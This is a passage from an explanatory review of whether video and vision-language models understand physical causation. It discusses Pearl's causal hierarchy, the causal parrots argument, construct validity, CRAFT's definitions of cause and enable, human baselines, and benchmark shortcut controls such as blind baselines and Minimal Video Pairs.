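Motamed and colleagues also present the sceptics' side. A model that trains on video can't test what an action does, as a child can by pushing a tower of blocks, so it faces the "nearly impossible task" of telling correlation from causation. In cooking videos, for example, pot lids rattle when steam rises. A viewer who never touches a pot can learn that the two go together without learning whether holding the lid still would stop the steam. The sceptics also argue that a model can produce realistic video just by reproducing common patterns from an enormous collection of clips.

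Pearl's three levels of question, about seeing, doing and imagining, make this objection more precise. *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines all three with a structural causal model, a list of rules that each compute one variable from other variables and unobserved background factors.

Answering a question about seeing leaves the rules unchanged. Answering a question about doing means replacing one rule with a fixed value, as when a health official gives a drug to every patient regardless of symptoms. Answering a question about imagining also means changing a rule, but the background factors stay as they were in the case that really occurred. CRAFT's extra runs follow this last pattern.

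Bareinboim and colleagues use an invented disease to show how much the answers can differ. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to the disease. A drug saves all the resistant patients, but everyone else who takes it dies. Doctors usually prescribe it only for a symptom that non-resistant patients never develop.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | What share of patients survived with the drug, and without it? | 74% and 32% |
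| Doing | What share would survive if everyone took the drug, and if nobody did? | 25% and 40% |
| Imagining | Of the patients who died without the drug, what share would have lived if they had taken it? | 2% |

Giving the drug to everyone would lower survival, even though the hospital's records alone make it look as if the drug more than doubled a patient's chances of survival. The records are misleading because the doctors' choices depended on a symptom linked to resistance.

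Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version of this point, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. For almost any structural causal model, another model would produce the same data at a lower level but give different answers at a higher level. "Almost any" means here that the chance of picking an exception at random is zero.

In a second invented example, half the patients take a drug, and half of each group recover. These records fit a drug that does nothing, but they also fit one that would raise recovery from 50% to 75% if everyone took it. More records of the same kind or more computing power would not show which drug it was.

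### What the theorem implies for models trained on text and video

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues from such results that a model that has only seen which events go together cannot compute the effect of an intervention "without supplementary causal knowledge". It concludes that any apparent causal reasoning must come from regularities in the training data, "rather than from genuine causal understanding". But this conclusion doesn't follow if the training data contain the supplementary knowledge, or if the model can gain it in some other way.

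Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result. Much research on causation is about the assumptions that, together with observations, allow causal conclusions. They also note that anyone who knows the mechanisms, as may be possible in Newtonian physics, can simulate them to get causal answers. A model that had learned the right rules of motion from video could do the same. The theorem neither guarantees nor rules out that a model would learn those rules by watching.

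Benchmarks built with a physics engine are also a favourable case, because the starting state determines everything that happens in the simulation. In a simple example from Bareinboim and colleagues, one variable completely determines another, and the results of experiments are enough to answer counterfactual questions too. If everything that matters in a CRAFT scene is visible at the start, working out what would have happened without the ball is the same task as predicting a new scene with no ball. The two tasks differ when a quantity that matters is hidden. For example, if a viewer can learn the block's mass only from how it moved when the ball hit it, they need the original clip to answer the counterfactual question.

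Training data can also record interventions, since people push, drop and remove things on camera. But the model did not choose these interventions, and the people who did seldom chose at random. Jenga players, for example, pull out the loose blocks, so their videos make removing a block look safer than it is.

Training text may contain causal conclusions that people have already drawn. Pearl said in an interview with Mackenzie (2023), his co-author on *The Book of Why*, that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made him reconsider his proof that observational studies alone cannot answer causal questions. He had not allowed for training text that itself contained causal information. Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, argue that models like GPT-4 have refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, but that his structural causal models are still valuable.

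The theorem therefore cannot settle whether a vision-language model reasons causally. The model's training data may have contained enough causal information, but experiments are needed to show whether the model uses that information to work out new cases.

### The "causal parrots" argument

If training text contains causal facts, a model may just be repeating them. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with altitude and temperature. A researcher can measure both in many places and infer that altitude affects temperature, while a language model can pick up the same conclusion from Wikipedia. Zečević and colleagues regard learning from the measurements as understanding, but not reading the conclusion.

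Zečević and colleagues describe the training text as data from a "meta" model, a structural causal model whose variables are facts about another structural causal model. The sentence "altitude affects temperature" is an observation at the meta level, and a language model can learn it like any other pattern in text. In the model of the physical world, the same sentence is the answer to a question about intervening. A system that only observes can therefore answer questions about interventions correctly without contradicting the theorem. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error.

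To prove the conjecture, they would have to identify the meta model behind the training text, show that repeating the facts is the best strategy in training, and show that language models give those facts as answers. They think the first two may be infeasible, so they tested only whether models give the right answers.

One of their tests had 36 written questions about everyday physics, such as what you can infer about a table when a ball rolls off it. GPT-3 answered 61% correctly and GPT-4 about 90%. An early version of the paper was public while GPT-4 was being trained, so the training data may have included the questions. Both models are several generations old, and their scores matter only as part of the argument.

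GPT-3's answers to one trick question look like parroting. It answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. When the prompt attributed this claim to "most people" and continued with "but in reality", GPT-3 completed the sentence correctly. The new wording added no information about weight, but it resembled the way people usually introduce the correct answer to a trick question.

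Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that language models were very accurate at deciding which of two named variables causes the other. Zečević and colleagues replied that the dataset has only 108 pairs, that its compilers don't guarantee that every answer is correct, and that the models saw the variables' names but no measurements. For a familiar pair such as altitude and temperature, a model can answer correctly by recalling which one causes the other.

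It is unclear, however, what success would count against the conjecture. On questions such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, GPT-3's score rose from 45% to 100% once the prompt included worked examples with different letters. Zečević and colleagues respond that they can no longer distinguish understanding from copying the reasoning in the examples. They would accept success without worked examples as a real test, but such a correct answer might still come from something in the training text.

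In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave people and four language models problems in which two causes share an effect, and asked how likely one variable was, given evidence about the others. The models' answers ranged from human-like to close to what probability theory prescribes. This task is more demanding than naming a cause, because a model has to combine several pieces of evidence to answer well. But a defender of the conjecture could reply that textbooks contain many such problems.

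The parrots argument changes when the test is a video, because encyclopedias don't cover whether the small yellow cube in a particular CRAFT clip would have reached the basket without the brown circle. The model has to apply something general to the clip, which may be knowledge of how collisions work or a rule of thumb, such as that a block usually moves because of whatever touched it last. So on a video test, the equivalent of reciting is giving the typical answer and ignoring the details of the clip.

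Video models also fare better than language models by Zečević and colleagues' own standard. They deny that language models are causal partly because these models train on text rather than physical measurements. Video is much closer to measurement, and they left image-based models for future work.

### The measurement view

Part of this dispute is about what "understand" means. On the prediction view, a model that answered every question correctly after reading about physics would understand it. Zečević and colleagues would deny this because of how the model had learned. More test results can't resolve this disagreement. People who hold the measurement view want researchers to define the ability first, and then claim no more than the test can support.

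Their main tool is construct validity, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955 for tests of qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality traits. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply it to claims based on AI benchmark scores. The same score can be good evidence for a narrow claim and poor evidence for a broad one. They consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they want more clarity when people stretch the results to cover "logical reasoning".

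Comparing a test's scores with those of other tests can help show what it measures. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same ability. If CRAFT's counterfactual questions measure counterfactual reasoning about objects, models that do well on them should also do well on CLEVRER's counterfactual questions. A test has discriminant validity if its scores are not closely correlated with those of tests of different abilities. If a model's CRAFT score could be predicted equally well from its ability to name colours or follow instructions, the score would be weak evidence about causal reasoning.

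Two physics benchmarks might rank models in the same order just because larger models do better on both, so agreement alone doesn't show that they test the same ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that model size affects benchmark scores so strongly that standard statistical methods for finding a shared ability tend to find size instead. To find out whether the benchmarks share anything more specific, researchers would have to compare models of similar size or adjust for size statistically.

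Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between how realistic a model's videos looked and how well they matched real physical events. This comparison works as a discriminant check, but with only eight entries, it could easily have failed to detect a moderate correlation.

Few benchmark papers do all of this. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. They found:

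- 78.2% of the articles defined the ability that the benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
- 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.
- 35.2% compared the benchmark with others that measure something similar, and 32.4% included a human baseline.
- 16.0% used statistical tests or gave estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

Almost every article had a weakness in at least one area. Some of the judgments behind these figures are uncertain because two reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately well. The review also left out benchmarks that require video, such as CLEVRER and CRAFT, but it gives reasons to examine them in the same way. For example, Bean and colleagues recommend that designers separately test any extra skill a task requires, so that a model's trouble with the answer format is not mistaken for trouble with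 reasoning.

A benchmark with poor construct validity is weak evidence for or against understanding, and a low score can mislead as much as a high one. A weakness of the measurement view is that critics can always ask for a stricter definition of understanding after a model has passed. Researchers can guard against this by stating in advance which results would count for and against the claim that a model understands.

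### Where the views disagree

Evidence can bear on six questions that divide the three views or decide how much a score is worth.

- **Are the stored answers right?** A score measures agreement with an answer key. If people who watch the clip often disagree with the key, or if the key depends on a disputed definition of "cause", a model may lose marks for a reasonable answer.
- **Does the model use the video?** The prediction view assumes that it does. A blind baseline with almost the same score would undermine a high score on any of the three views.
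- **Which step goes wrong?** If a written account of the events removes most of a model's errors, the appeal to competence holds up. If the errors remain, the model may be unable to find the quantity that decides the outcome, or to calculate with it.
- **Does a video model represent what decides the outcome?** A model that simulates a collision needs information about speed and mass. One that reproduces typical clips can often do without it. Researchers can look for this information inside the model, and can check whether changing it changes the prediction.
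- **Does it count if the model runs a simulation?** A vision-language model might write a program for a physics engine and report the result. Someone who thinks understanding consists in reliable prediction could credit the model and the engine together. Someone who wants to know what the model itself can do would have to find out how much of the work was setting up the right scene.
- **Does success carry over?** On the prediction view, a model that does well should also cope with new layouts, unfamiliar objects and other tests of the same ability. On the shortcut view, its score should drop when the familiar regularities no longer hold.

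## What models are marked against: definitions of cause and human performance

CRAFT's answer key for causal questions depends on a debatable definition of "cause". Researchers also compare models with people, but people score well below 100% on these tests and make systematic mistakes about physics.

### CRAFT's rule as a truth table

CRAFT's rule for the three verbs depends on whether the patient was moving when the simulation began, whether the event happened in the clip, and whether it still happens when the scripts rerun the simulation without the affector.

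| Patient moving at the start? | Event happens in the clip? | Event happens without the affector? | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | Cause |
| Yes | Yes | No | Enable |
| Yes | No | Yes | Prevent |
| No | No | Yes | None |
| Either | Yes | Yes | None |
| Either | No | No | None |

The first column stands in for what Ates and colleagues call the patient's "intention". An object that starts out moving counts as intending to do whatever the question mentions, such as entering the basket. An object that starts at rest counts as having no such intention, even if gravity is about to pull it down.

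For "cause", the paper states only that the patient must start at rest and implies the removal test, but the program for the sample question in CRAFT applies both conditions. The rows for "enable" and "prevent" follow the paper's wording.

The rule checks the patient's speed at a single moment and ignores its direction, so a ball that starts out rolling away from the basket counts as intending to enter it.

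### Other accounts of the same verbs

CRAFT draws on Force Dynamics Theory, which defines the verbs differently. The linguist Leonard Talmy set out the theory in *Force Dynamics in Language and Cognition* (1988). He argued that many verbs describe one object that tends to move or stay at rest, and a second object that opposes that tendency or stops opposing it. For example, a plug that comes loose "lets" the water flow out of a tank because the water already tended to flow.

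Talmy's evidence came from language. The psychologist Phillip Wolff turned Talmy's idea into predictions about how people would describe what they see. In *Representing causation* (2007), he distinguished the verbs by three features: whether the patient has a tendency towards the result, whether the affector's force agrees with that tendency ("concordance"), and whether the result occurs.

| Verb | Tendency towards the result? | Concordance? | Result occurs? |
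|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | No | No | Yes |
| Enable or help | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prevent | Yes | No | No |

Wolff showed people animations of fans blowing on a boat and asked them to describe each one by choosing a sentence with "cause", "help" or "prevent". Their choices largely followed the pattern in the table. Unlike CRAFT's rule, this account does not require a second run. If a fan speeds up a boat that would have reached a buoy anyway, the fan helped it get there under this account, but no verb applies under CRAFT's rule because removing the fan doesn't change whether the boat reaches the buoy.

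Sloman, Barbey and Hotaling (2009), in *A causal model theory of the meaning of cause, enable, and prevent*, define these three verbs without referring to forces. In their theory, "A causes B" means that a person's model of the situation contains a causal link from A to B. "A enables B" means that the model contains this link, that A is necessary for B, and that B has another cause. For instance, oxygen enables a fire that a spark causes. "A prevents B" means that A makes B less likely. The theory accounted for the results of their four experiments.

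The counterfactual simulation model of Gerstenberg and colleagues is closest to CRAFT's rule, because it also compares what happened with what would have happened without the affector. But it includes other tests, such as whether the affector would have been enough by itself and whether it changed how the outcome came about. In *The language of causation*, Beller, Bennett and Gerstenberg (2020) applied the approach to words. They asked people to choose among "caused", "enabled", "affected" and "made no difference" for clips of colliding objects. Their model also accounts for how informative each expression would be to a listener, so the best description depends partly on the alternatives available, which a yes-or-no question about one verb does not offer.

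### Scenes where the definitions disagree

The following scenes are invented illustrations. The verdicts come from applying CRAFT's rule and Wolff's three features to each one.

| Scene | CRAFT's rule | Force dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Two balls hit a resting block together, and either would have knocked it into the basket | Neither ball causes it | Both balls cause it |
| A ball rests on a cube; a circle knocks the cube away and the ball falls into the basket | The circle causes it | The circle enables it |
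| A ball is rolling away from the basket; a cube knocks it back and in | The cube enables it | The cube causes it |
| A cube holds up a resting ball that would otherwise fall into the basket | No verb applies | The cube prevents it |

In the first scene, the block still enters the basket whichever of the two balls the scripts remove, so under CRAFT's rule neither ball caused it to enter, even though the block was at rest until they hit it. Under force dynamics, both balls caused it to enter, because each pushed against the block's tendency to stay where it was. In the counterfactual simulation model, each ball fails the removal test but passes the test of whether it would have been enough alone.

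The second scene meets all of CRAFT's conditions for "cause" because the ball starts at rest, enters the basket in the clip and stays out when the circle is absent. According to force dynamics, gravity gives the ball a tendency to fall and the circle only takes away its support, like the plug that comes loose and lets the water out. Someone who answered that the circle enabled the fall would lose marks on both the "cause" and "enable" questions.

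Scenes like these may be uncommon. The main psychological theories of physical causation often agree about a given case, as Mao, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *CLEVRER-Humans*, a version of CLEVRER with causal labels from people. Researchers could search the logs of the extra runs that come with CRAFT for disputed cases and check whether a model errs more often on those cases.

### How people label collisions

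Mao and colleagues compared three ways of labelling pairs of events in 50 CLEVRER videos. By their description, CLEVRER's own rule counts an earlier event as a cause of a later one if the two share an object. The second rule counts event A as a cause of event B if B would not happen with the objects involved in A removed, except any also involved in B. (The paper's written definition leaves out the "not", apparently by mistake.) For the third, people judged whether one event was "responsible for" the other.

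CLEVRER's rule identified 96% of the relations that people considered causal, but people accepted only 62% of the relations it marked as causal. In one video, the rule marks a metal sphere as a cause of a rubber sphere leaving the scene, but people disagree because the rubber sphere would have left anyway. In another, the rule marks the "presence" of a cyan object as a cause, while people regard the object's collision as the more direct cause.

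The removal rule would correct the mistake about the rubber sphere, but it identified only 54% of the relations that people called causal, and people accepted 61% of the relations it identified. These figures deserve little weight, however, because at least one entry in the table must be wrong. If the 61% and the table's other percentages were all correct, the relations that were causal by both human judgment and the removal rule would outnumber all those that people called causal, which is impossible.

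Despite that error, the comparison gives a reason to doubt that either rule closely matches ordinary judgments. It does not test CRAFT's rule directly, because participants judged responsibility rather than choosing between causing and enabling.

### Human scores on CRAFT

Ates and colleagues divided 481 randomly chosen CRAFT questions into five parts and gave each of 101 adults one part to answer online. Participants could watch a clip as often as they liked before moving on to the question. The researchers kept only the 56 people who answered at least 75% of their questions, so the results may overstate how well a typical volunteer would do.

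These participants scored 76.60% overall and 71.27% on causal questions. They scored 78.22% on causal questions with a yes-or-no answer, where guessing gets 50%, and 57.78% on those that required a count, such as the number of objects a block enables to enter the basket.

The instructions mentioned that some questions would be about whether an object helps or hinders an event and gave an example with the word "allow", but they did not teach CRAFT's definitions. Participants therefore had to rely on their ordinary understanding of the verbs. The small networks could have learned those definitions, because they trained on about 35,000 questions with answers from the key. A current vision-language model that is given only the clip and the question would be in much the same position as the participants.

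A pilot study in the first version of the paper suggests that people lost marks because of the definitions. Twelve adults agreed with the answer key on 90.9% of "prevent" questions, but on only 66.67% of "cause" questions and 59.09% of "enable" questions. CRAFT distinguishes causing from enabling by whether the patient was moving at the start. The pilot was very small (13 correct answers out of 22 would give 59.09%), and people might also have found the "cause" and "enable" scenes harder to follow. Researchers could test which explanation is right by teaching one group the rule and comparing its score with that of an untaught group. If the taught group did much better, many of the original "errors" were disagreements about what the words mean.

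#### Inconsistent human figures

The published human scores are inconsistent. In the main results, people score 83.07% on counterfactual questions, but in the detailed results they score 78.57% on the counterfactual questions that require counting and 77.65% on the yes-or-no ones. The combined score is a weighted average of these two, so it should be about 78% if the detailed results are right.

The correction to the human score affects the comparison with BERT-D, the language model given a written account of the events. BERT-D scored 79.34% on counterfactual questions in the hard setting, below the first human figure but above the corrected one.

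The overall human score of 76.60% must come from a mix of questions with a larger share of difficult ones, probably causal, than the hard test has. Weighted by the hard test's proportions, the human category scores would average 83 or 84%. Ates and colleagues report a gap of more than 29 percentage points between people and the best network that used images or video, but the gap would be about 36 points with the same mix of questions for both. The different mixes also mean that BERT-D's overall score of 84.90% does not show that it beat people by eight points.

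In the detailed results that Ates and colleagues published, human scores also ranged from 30.77% to 96.30% across the 20 scene layouts. Scores on the four layouts used for the hard test were 56.25%, 61.54%, 77.88% and 88.14%. Some of these percentages may come from very few answers; 30.77%, for example, could be 4 correct out of 13. But layouts where people often disagree with the key might also contain events that are hard to see, or many scenes where the definition matters. Those layouts would be a good place for anyone reusing CRAFT to start checking the key.

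#### Removing near misses

The perturbation filter deals with another way the answer key could be unfair. Suppose a block slides along a platform and stops just short of the edge. If it had started slightly further forward, it would have fallen into the basket. The simulator computes a definite answer, but a viewer cannot measure the starting position precisely enough to know it.

The scripts dropped any question whose answer changed when they slightly altered the starting conditions. This is fairer to human viewers and also helps models with blurry input. The video networks received the 256-pixel-wide clips at a width of 112 pixels, so each input pixel covered more than two original pixels in each direction.

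The filter can't remove every near miss, because a viewer's uncertainty about an object's position may be larger than the shift the scripts tried. It may also make the test easier for a model that uses rules of thumb, since the remaining scenes tend to have clearer outcomes. It also doesn't resolve disputed definitions of cause: the scene in which two balls hit a block together could easily pass, because either ball could still knock the block in after small changes in their positions.

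### Human and model scores on CausalVQA

For questions about filmed scenes, people provide both the correct answers and the scores that models are compared with. The benchmark *CausalVQA* contains 793 multiple-choice questions about clips of activities such as basketball, rock climbing and cooking, filmed from a participant's point of view. Each question has five options and comes in two versions, which differ in the order of the options and the wording of the wrong ones. Its designers recruited 273 people with no training for the task, and 15 people answered each version of a question.

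The table compares their scores with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the six models tested in June 2025.

| Question type | Questions | People (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 288 | 90.63 | 76.04 |
| Planning | 141 | 83.99 | 68.76 |
| Anticipation | 208 | 83.54 | 45.19 |
| Counterfactual | 89 | 76.57 | 49.45 |
| Hypothetical | 67 | 75.92 | 52.23 |
| All | 793 | 84.78 | 61.66 |

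The overall gap is 23 points, but part of it comes from the scoring. A model had to answer both versions correctly, while no person saw both. The human figures are evidently scores on single versions, because people scored about 60% on the hard questions, which are defined as those that between 37% and 70% of annotators answered correctly. Requiring two different annotators to both answer correctly would have made that score far lower. Models typically scored 10 to 12% lower under the stricter rule, so a fair comparison would reduce the gap to between 11 and 16 points.

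The selection of questions also favoured people. The designers removed 14% of the questions in the final round because the most common human answer differed from the key, and they thought these questions were probably faulty. But a majority of people can also be wrong about physics, and this step would remove questions that exposed such errors too. Earlier, they had removed about 39% of the questions because a language model answered both versions correctly without the video. That filter was meant to prevent shortcuts, but it also removed questions that language models found easy.

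The models' input may explain some of the gap on anticipation questions, which are about what will happen next. Gemini received ten frames from each clip. Clips average about 25 seconds, so the frames were typically about 2.5 seconds apart, which makes it hard to judge which way a person is moving. The designers also switched off Gemini's "thinking" features.

CausalVQA uses the label "counterfactual" more broadly than CRAFT does. One of its sample questions is whether another object would be available if the one a player is using got away. The correct answer is another ball on the blue floor, which a model could find by looking for a ball. A high score on the counterfactual questions would therefore be weak evidence that a model could work out the course of a collision that never happened.

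The scores from June 2025 are too old to represent the models of late 2026. The more recent *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) compared 27 models and still found a gap between models and humans. Errors included misjudging a golf ball's final position relative to a person in the scene, and naming the wave or water instead of the shore when asked about a surfer's orientation. Such errors would lower a score on a physical reasoning test, but they concern point of view more than physics. Models that did well in one category of questions also tended to do well in the others, with correlations between 0.753 and 0.961, so the categories may partly measure the same general ability.

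### Whether models make the same mistakes as people

Two test takers can get the same score by answering different questions correctly. To check for this, Li, Zheng and colleagues compared answers clip by clip in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026). They used Physion, a benchmark of simulated scenes with 1,200 test clips in eight scenarios, such as dominoes, towers and falling objects. Each clip stops early, and the test taker predicts whether two marked objects will touch. About 100 people had already made this prediction for each clip.

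V-JEPA2, which learns from video by predicting internal features of missing parts, came closest to human accuracy. Li and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained eight small networks, or probes, from different random starting points to predict contact from its features. The probes averaged 73.2% accuracy, compared with 74.2% for people. But the probes' majority answer differed from the human participants' majority answer on 26.4% of clips.

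Li and colleagues contrast this with a human disagreement rate of only 4.8%, which they measured by repeatedly splitting the participants into two halves and comparing the majority answer of each half. This rate can be much lower than the rate at which individuals disagree. If 70 of 100 people say that the objects will touch, two people chosen at random will disagree about 42% of the time, but the majorities of two groups of 50 will almost always agree. The 4.8% shows that the human majority is stable, and the model differs from that majority far more often than chance variation among participants would explain. It doesn't show that the model is further from a typical person than another person would be.

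The model and the human majority also agreed more often than expected from their accuracy alone. If each were right on 74% of clips and their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 38%. If the human majority were more accurate than the average person, say right on 80% of clips, they would disagree on about 36%. They actually disagreed on 26.4%, so the model and the people tended to get some of the same clips wrong.

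#### Systematic human errors

The same data show that people make systematic mistakes about physics. On clips where fewer than half the participants were right, their average accuracy was 30.7%. If they had been guessing, the clips that fell below 50% by chance would have averaged about 46%. Something in these scenes led most people to the same wrong answer. Li and colleagues describe examples in which plausible but incorrect paths misled people.

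V-JEPA2 scored 50.4% on these clips, which is about chance level. It made the human errors less often than people did, but that score is no evidence that it understood the scenes better. Li and colleagues chose the clips because people did badly on them, so almost any model with different errors would have scored higher than people.

#### What might explain the differences

V-JEPA2 scored 11.8 points higher than people on "linking" scenes, but 10.5 points lower on dominoes and 11.8 points lower on rolling and sliding. Li and colleagues warn that some of the rolling and sliding clips are sensitive to how the scene was rendered. They suggest that the model does well when the geometry is enough and that people do better when they have to follow a chain of events.

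To test this idea, Li and colleagues tried to predict how far the model and people would differ on each clip. Predictions based on 66 features of the scene and the motion before the clip stopped were worse than always guessing the average difference. Predictions based on 23 features of what happened afterwards explained about 29% of the variation. This would make sense if people simulate the future and the model relies on cues in the visible part. But the later features are closely related to the correct answer, and when either the model or people get a clip wrong and the other gets it right, the difference between them also depends on that answer. Li and colleagues call the result "suggestive rather than conclusive".

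In another comparison, the model and the people disagreed on 10.5% of the clips in which contact had already happened and 26.8% of the rest. That fits the idea that the difference comes from prediction, but the 10.5% is only four disagreements in about 38 clips.

V-JEPA2 and people disagreed much more on Physion++, a related benchmark about hidden properties such as mass and friction. They gave different answers on 50.1% of clips, although the model was right on 70.44%. The clips and procedure differed from those in the main experiment, so the increase may not come from the hidden properties alone.

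These findings are about video encoders with trained probes. Vision-language models, which answer in words, might make different mistakes. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on tasks from psychology about intuitive physics and causal reasoning. The models performed worse than people in both areas, but they are older than those in use in late 2026. Repeating the clip-by-clip comparison with current vision-language models would show whether their errors have become more like people's.

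### What a match with people would show

Matching human accuracy on one set of questions is weak evidence that a model uses the same method as people, as V-JEPA2's results illustrate. A shared method would be more likely if the model also made the same mistakes as people and was uncertain about the same clips. Battaglia and colleagues used this kind of evidence when they found that a simulation with random errors matched human judgments better than an exact one.

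A model could still reproduce human errors without reasoning the way people do. It might have learned from people's written answers, including their wrong ones, or from training in which people rewarded answers that seemed right to them. Researchers could reduce this possibility by testing models on new scenes where people make mistakes that nobody had described before the model was trained.

A mismatch between a model's answers and people's is also hard to interpret without knowing who was right. People get about 26% of Physion's questions wrong on average, so a model that made no mistakes would disagree with the average person that often. There is no reason to want those errors in a robot that predicts whether a stack of boxes will fall. But when a question asks whether one object caused or enabled another's fall, the meanings of "caused" and "enabled" depend on how people use them. If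 most people who had seen exactly what happened still rejected the answer in the key, that would be a reason to change the key.

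## Whether models answer from the video or from the question and prior knowledge

A model can correctly answer many questions about a video without using the video. Researchers have several ways to detect this, but each reveals only some shortcuts.

### Right answers without looking

The wording of a question sometimes reveals the event, as when a question about why an apple dropped tells the reader that it fell. Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) warn in *ChronoPhyBench* that a model can link "apple" and "drop" to "falling" by association alone. Testing a blind baseline, which gets the question but not the video, can detect this. On CRAFT's causal questions, the blind baseline did as well as the networks that also had the video.

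Other questions have neutral wording but a predictable answer, such as whether a glass broke when it fell off a table. To prevent this, a benchmark has to balance its answers within each kind of scene, not just across the whole benchmark. If half of all the answers are "yes", but glasses always break and plastic cups never do, a model can get every question right by reading only the word "glass" or "cup".

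The options can also give away the correct answer, for instance if it is usually the longest or the only one that makes physical sense. Researchers can check for this by showing a model the options without the question or the video. In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) generated training questions from altered clips and balanced the length of the correct option and how plausible a language model rated each option from the text alone.

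Another control keeps the question but swaps the clip for one with a different answer. A model that uses the video should change its answer. Kim and colleagues tested this with questions about whether one copy of a clip plays faster than, slower than, or at the same speed as another. A small vision-language model with ordinary training on captions and question-answer pairs scored 33.7%, where guessing gets 33.3%. When the researchers changed the speeds in a clip, the model's answer stayed the same in 89% of cases. Yet a probe trained on the video encoder's features got 86.7% of the same questions right, so the model had the information but did not use it. When the training also included altered clips whose answers depended on the change, the model's score rose to 92.8%.

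### How common the problem is

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, ran such controls on up to 300 questions from each of 115 video benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as broken if a model with restricted input scored within five percentage points of a reference model given the full video.

Thirty-five benchmarks broke without any video frames, meaning that models did about as well as they did with the full video. Of these, 17 broke when the model saw only the answer options or always picked the most common answer position, 13 more when it also saw the question, and five more when it could learn from the benchmark's other questions and answers. Another 27 broke when the model saw single frames or captions, and 15 more when the video was shuffled or shortened. The remaining 38 did not break. Some of the 35 broke only because models scored close to chance even with the full video,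 so a benchmark can break without being easy.

Results for individual benchmarks vary widely. The table gives percentages of correct answers from the audit.

| Benchmark | Subject | Chance | No video | One frame | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContPhy | Simulated liquids, ropes and cloth | 39.6 | 33.1 | 47.2 | 55.8 |
| TOMATO | Motion and its changes over time | 19.9 | 19.0 | 22.3 | 47.0 |
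| Vinoground | Order of events | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.3 | 86.3 |
| VAU-Bench | Unusual events | 25.0 | 96.0 | 94.8 | 94.4 |

On VAU-Bench, adding the video did not raise the score. On the other three benchmarks, the score without video was no better than chance, and 32 frames raised it by 23 to 36 points, a gain that clues in the text cannot explain. But more than half of the gain on ContPhy came from the first frame, so only the rest could have come from seeing how things moved.

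### Minimal Video Pairs

Removing the video shows whether a question can be answered from text alone, but not whether a model uses the video when it has it. *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by pairing every item with another that has a nearly identical clip and the same question but the opposite correct answer. A model gets credit only if it answers both items correctly.

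The clips come from nine existing datasets. According to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*, a public ranking run by Meta's AI research group, they were paired automatically. The two clips in a pair had to look alike and share a question but have different stored answers. Pairing is easy with IntPhys, the predecessor of IntPhys 2, which already contains possible and impossible versions of the same scene, and with Vinoground, which already consists of pairs. It is harder with Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of people handling objects, because different people filmed the clips. Two of them may look alike and still differ in details other than the one that decides the answer.

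The public description of the dataset, *minimal_video_pairs*, lists 54,828 questions, or 27,414 pairs if every question has exactly one partner. The dataset also has a smaller "mini" set for quicker tests.

| Subject | Sources | Full set | Mini set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People handling objects | Perception Test, Something-Something v2 | 14,046 | 5,724 |
| A robot moving objects | Language Table | 25,796 | 2,000 |
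| Intuitive physics and collisions | IntPhys, InfLevel, GRASP, CLEVRER | 12,220 | 8,680 |
| Temporal reasoning | STAR, Vinoground | 2,766 | 2,012 |

The full and mini sets have different mixes of questions, which affects how their scores compare. Questions about the robot make up 47% of the full set but 11% of the mini set, while the share about intuitive physics rises from 22% to 47%. If every question counted equally, a model that is good with robot clips and poor at collisions would score higher on the full set than on the mini set.

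In 2025 the best openly available model scored 40.2%, compared with 92.9% for people and 25% for random guessing. People could not have scored that high if many of the automatically matched pairs had wrong answers or no visible difference.

#### Why half right can mean 25% or zero

Pair accuracy, like CLEVRER's per-question accuracy, depends on where a model's mistakes fall. For example, the three models in this table each answer 100 pairs (200 two-option items) and get about half the items right.

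| How the model answers | Items right (of 200) | Pairs right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random for each clip | About 100 | About 25 |
| Gives the same answer to both clips of a pair | 100 | 0 |
| Gets both clips right in half the pairs and both wrong in the others | 100 | 50 |

Random guessing gets both clips right in a quarter of the pairs (0.5 × 0.5). A model that ignores the video gives the same answer for both clips, because the question is the same. The correct answers are opposite, so it never gets both right and scores zero. Krojer and colleagues therefore expect models that rely only on textual or visual biases to score below random guessing.

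If a model gets a share *a* of the items right, its pair accuracy can be anything from 2*a* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) up to *a*. A model with a pair accuracy of 40.2% therefore got between 40.2% and 70.1% of the items right, while people, at 92.9%, got between 92.9% and 96.5%. The 53-point gap in pair accuracy may be as small as 23 points in item accuracy.

A pair score also doesn't measure how many pairs a model can tell apart. A model would score 40.2% if it answered 40.2% of the pairs correctly from the video and gave the same answer to both clips in the rest. It would score about the same if it answered only 20% of the pairs correctly from the video and guessed separately on each remaining clip, because it would get both clips right in about a quarter of the remaining pairs (20% + 0.25 × 80% = 40%). Researchers could distinguish the two cases by publishing how often a model gives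 both clips the same answer.

#### The newest scores

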